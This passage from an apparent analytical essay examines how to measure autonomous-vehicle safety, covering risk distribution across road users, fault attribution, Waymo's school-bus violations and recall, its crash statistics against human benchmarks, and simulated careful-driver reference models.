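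Goodall's bridge resembles the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argues that the trolley problem is a poor model of a self-driving car, because a driving policy makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty, while the bystander makes one choice and knows what will follow. The policy could learn the "right" answer to a dilemma only if engineers specified that answer and trained it on hundreds or thousands of similar cases. For Roff, the ethical questions are about the objectives engineers choose and the trade-offs those objectives contain.

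The Santa Monica crash supports her argument. At a constant braking rate, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from 15.9 mph. If Waymo's figure for the impact speed is right, a car approaching at 15 mph and braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped before it reached the girl. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, and the limit at the crash site was 25 mph. The outcome therefore depended on an ordinary choice of speed, made before the girl was in the road.

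Goodall would reply that even a perfect car sometimes can't avoid a crash, such as when it is boxed in at a red light and a truck approaches from behind. Both points can be right. A policy trained on H(θ) uses the same severity function in an emergency as when it chooses a speed past a school, and it makes choices like the speed one far more often.

### Who bears the risk

Two policies can also injure the same number of people equally badly but differ in whom they injure. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes hypothetical cars that halve road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. It also quotes a less extreme example from Goodall, in which a car kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians.

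Total deaths fall by 900 in Goodall's example. If a pedestrian's death has weight w and an occupant's has weight 1, the weighted total changes by 100w − 1,000, so the car counts as an improvement for any w below 10. A designer who objects to the transfer itself, whatever the totals, can set a limit for each group instead:

minimise H(θ) subject to R_k(θ) ≤ b_k for every group k.

Here R_k is the risk to a member of group k, and b_k could be the risk that human drivers impose on that group now. Goodall's car exceeds the limit for pedestrians no matter how many occupants it saves. In training, each limit would need its own Lagrange multiplier.

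Using limits avoids having to choose the weight w, but it requires choosing how to group people and how to measure risk. If all pedestrians form one group, a policy can still lower the risk to adults by raising it for children. If the groups are very small, nobody can measure their risks. Risk per kilometre walked and risk per year can rank the same two policies differently when one group walks more than another.

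In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving addressed both total harm and harm to individuals. As Koopman and Widen report, its rule 2 justifies licensing an automated system only if the system promises less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". Rule 3 allows risks that technology can't remove, as long as the balance stays positive. Because this standard concerns harm, it already requires some severity function. It has the great merit of not demanding perfection while human drivers go on killing people. A 2017 RAND study by Kalra and Groves popularised a strong version, in which cars should be deployed even if they are only 10% safer than human drivers.

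Rule 9 limits what a good aggregate outcome can justify. It prohibits weighing one life against another in an unavoidable crash and sacrificing people who don't benefit from the automation for those who do. The Commission also grants that reducing the number of victims may sometimes be justifiable, so it leaves partly open how far totals should count.

Koopman and Widen consider a positive balance necessary but not sufficient. They want it measured under like-for-like conditions, and they add that the car should

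- not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups;
- almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person;
- conform to the industry's own safety standards;
- pose no unreasonable risk in any single behaviour, whatever its average;
- meet ethical conditions such as openness about crashes and a clear answer to who is accountable.

They also suggest a rule for emergencies. Once harm seems likely, the car may try to reduce it but may not endanger anyone who wasn't already in danger. For example, it may not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several people on board. They concede that this rule is probably not optimal by utilitarian standards.

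A policy that respects every limit on the risk to individual road users can cause more deaths in total than one that doesn't. People who judge safety by the total will call the second policy safer, while people who think each road user has a claim not to be put at extra risk will prefer the first. Even an accurate crash probability can't settle this disagreement.

### Who caused the crash

Suppose two cars each crash once per million kilometres. Other drivers hit the first while it waits at red lights, whereas the second crashes when it runs red lights. Their crash probabilities are equal, but only the second car's driving needs to be corrected.

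O'Kelly and colleagues' risk-based framework assigns no blame, so by design it would score the two cars the same. Leaving blame out avoids having to define correct driving, and it stops a company from dropping a crash from its record by showing that someone else was mostly at fault.

Koopman and Widen give the example of a robotaxi crash in 2022. The robotaxi was turning left at night across the path of a speeding car. Because the car was in a turn-only lane, the robotaxi predicted that it would slow down and turn. The car went straight on, the robotaxi stopped in front of it, and several people were hurt. The other driver was more at fault, but the robotaxi could have prevented the crash by waiting a few seconds. In the left-turn example, the equivalent mistake is to assume that every oncoming driver yields. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would have a similar gap if its rules for who caused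 a crash were used to decide which crashes count.

Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to show that their cars have fewer at-fault crashes than human drivers and also fewer crashes overall. This is a sensible compromise, because the overall count covers defensive driving and the at-fault count identifies cars that run red lights. But someone has to assign fault, and Waymo doesn't publish fault, which it calls a legal determination.

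They also object to using a good average as an excuse. Courts judge each case on its own, and having saved 1,000 lives does not excuse a person for a homicide.

A car can also cause a crash without touching anyone. If it brakes hard for no visible reason, the driver behind may swerve and hit a cyclist. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched its own car, because police databases don't list vehicles that nothing touched. This treats both sides alike, but neither rate includes crashes that a driver provokes without contact. A tester can count these in a simulator by rerunning the episode with the same random draws but without the braking, and checking whether the cyclist is still hit.

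### Passing stopped school buses

A car can also break an important rule repeatedly without hitting anyone. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, 2025). The opening document lists no crashes or injuries.

Most of the known cases come from Austin, Texas. In a letter in NHTSA's investigation file, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing an update until November 17, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

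Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles on December 2, after its safety board considered evidence including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The NTSB is investigating another violation on January 12, 2026, along with the earlier ones. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the school district had confirmed 24 violations by then.

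The rule exists to prevent crashes, so in principle a good enough estimate of crash probability already includes the danger of breaking it. But that estimate is hard to get from crash records. Observing 24 passes without a collision is compatible with a risk of up to 12% per pass, at 95% confidence. If the risk were one in a thousand, then at 1.5 passes a week the first child would be hit after about 13 years on average, even if school never closed. For most of that time, a fleet's crash record would contain no sign of the danger.

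The estimate would also leave out some of the harm. Children learn that traffic stops for the bus, and if they can no longer rely on that, they are less safe around all cars. A car that makes people jump out of its way frightens them even if it misses them. The Tartu policy, for example, got no collision penalty for driving across in front of walking pedestrians.

A developer can give such behaviour its own penalty or limit. Waymo says its automated critic, for example, checks driving for safety, traffic-law compliance and comfortable braking. But each added term needs a weight and a definition that a program can check, and "frightened someone" is harder to define than "passed a bus with its stop sign out".

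### After the impact

Suppose two cars hit a pedestrian at the same speed. One stops and stays put. The other stops, then pulls over to clear the lane with the pedestrian still underneath. The crash indicator is 1 in both episodes, and every severity function in the table of impact speeds gives them the same penalty.

Training often leaves out what the vehicle should do after a collision. If the simulator ends the drive at the collision, as *SceneFactory* does, no later action can affect the return, so the policy is not trained in how to respond. The designer has to either let the episode continue and score what happens, or write separate rules for the vehicle's behaviour after a collision.

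In Santa Monica, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the girl walked to the kerb. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police arrived. NHTSA (2026) is nonetheless investigating Waymo's response after the impact and whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time.

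Stopping isn't always the right response. Koopman and Widen point out that a stopped car can block an ambulance or be hit by a train or another vehicle.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's safety page has the largest public record of driverless crashes, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It separates crashes by outcome, which partly addresses the objection about severity. All rates in the table are per million miles and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

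| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo, or in the benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The page's totals imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from human drivers, and 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58. Waymo uses an exact Poisson method for the 95% intervals around its own rates, which gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for three crashes. If the benchmark is taken as exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99% for serious crashes and between 79% and 85% for injury crashes.

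These intervals cover only chance variation in the number of crashes. The comparison also depends on how Waymo built the benchmark. It starts with police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where Waymo operates, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury-crash rate upward, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, which is still large. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo has no data to adjust for the time of day.

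The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The national rate of one crash per 829,000 km counts crashes, so a single vehicle is in a police-reported crash more often than that, about once per 470,000 km.

The percentages also depend heavily on the city. Waymo's injury rates are similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

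Waymo wrote the analysis itself, using crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. This makes the analysis much better than an unsupported claim, but Waymo still chose the outcomes and the adjustments.

Koopman and Widen suggest that newer safety equipment could give an autonomous car a good safety record even if it drives worse than a human, an effect they call a risk subsidy. In an insurance study, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared 25 million miles of Waymo's driving with human drivers in recent models. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers, and 92% fewer than drivers of cars of all ages. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

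Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of the benchmark's. The page doesn't show how often the Waymo was the car in front. If it usually was, most of these crashes would not be its fault under traffic law, but Koopman and Widen's question about cars that brake unexpectedly would apply.

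There were 7 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark. This is good evidence that risk has not shifted from car occupants to pedestrians as a whole. The published categories don't separate children from adults, and we would learn little from splitting only seven crashes.

Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers the mileage too low for a significant result. Any fatal crashes are counted among the three serious ones, except those for which Waymo couldn't obtain the police report in time. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles, which would mean 3.7 deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet with that rate would still have about a 12% chance of at most one death over the same distance. Waymo's mileage is also just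 short of what Kalra and Paddock's easiest goal for deaths requires.

### An attentive driver as the standard

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car that beats it improves on present traffic but may still drive worse than a careful person would. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while paying full attention. It therefore uses a model of such a driver and compares it with the Waymo car in the same simulated situation.

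Waymo's older model, NIEON, represents a sober driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Waymo (2022) says no human driver performs at this level, since everyone looks away sometimes. NIEON mainly models when such a driver would react. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor, the Reference Driver (ReD), which also models how the driver would respond and can represent a driver who anticipates a danger before it becomes urgent (Waymo, 2026).

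*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a research collaboration between Waymo and Delft University of Technology. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer.

1. It estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle appears and how fast that size is growing. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, which delays the response to a distant car that brakes.
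2. It samples possible futures for that vehicle, favouring those in which the vehicle follows traffic norms. If the vehicle breaks a norm, for example by drifting out of its lane, the model stops assuming that it will comply.
3. It calculates how badly its present plan would turn out in those futures and adds this "surprise" to a running total.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, it searches a limited number of new plans for the best one. Otherwise it continues with the old plan.
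5. It carries out the next action within human limits. Moving a foot between the pedals, for example, takes 0.2 seconds.

The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead that brakes suddenly and an oncoming car that cuts across. They then tested the model without changes on a third, a car that fails to yield at an intersection. They report a close match with human drivers in all three. This is better evidence than a fit to one situation, but all three involve another vehicle, so they don't show how well the model represents a driver's response to a child on foot.

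Comparing a car with a reference driver has an advantage over a crash rate because the tester can judge the car on a single conflict without knowing how common that conflict is. The tester can also compare impact speeds as well as collisions. However, an overall score across thousands of conflicts still needs weights. Tests that begin once the danger is visible also don't measure how often a policy gets into conflicts, so it could get into twice as many as a careful driver and still do better in every one.

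The Santa Monica comparison has this weakness. The 14 mph estimate came from the older model. If the modelled human also started at 17 mph and both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the human hit at 14 mph rather than 6 mph because they braked about a quarter of a second later. The comparison therefore covers reactions, while NHTSA's question about appropriate caution also covers the approach, including whether 17 mph was too fast beside a queue of cars outside a school.

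ReD is better suited to that question because it also models the approach, though Waymo's announcement doesn't apply it to this crash. The result would depend partly on the model's settings. In the research model, the driver's preferences include a desired speed, safety margins and a dislike of severe impacts, and someone has to decide how strong each should be for a careful driver passing a school.
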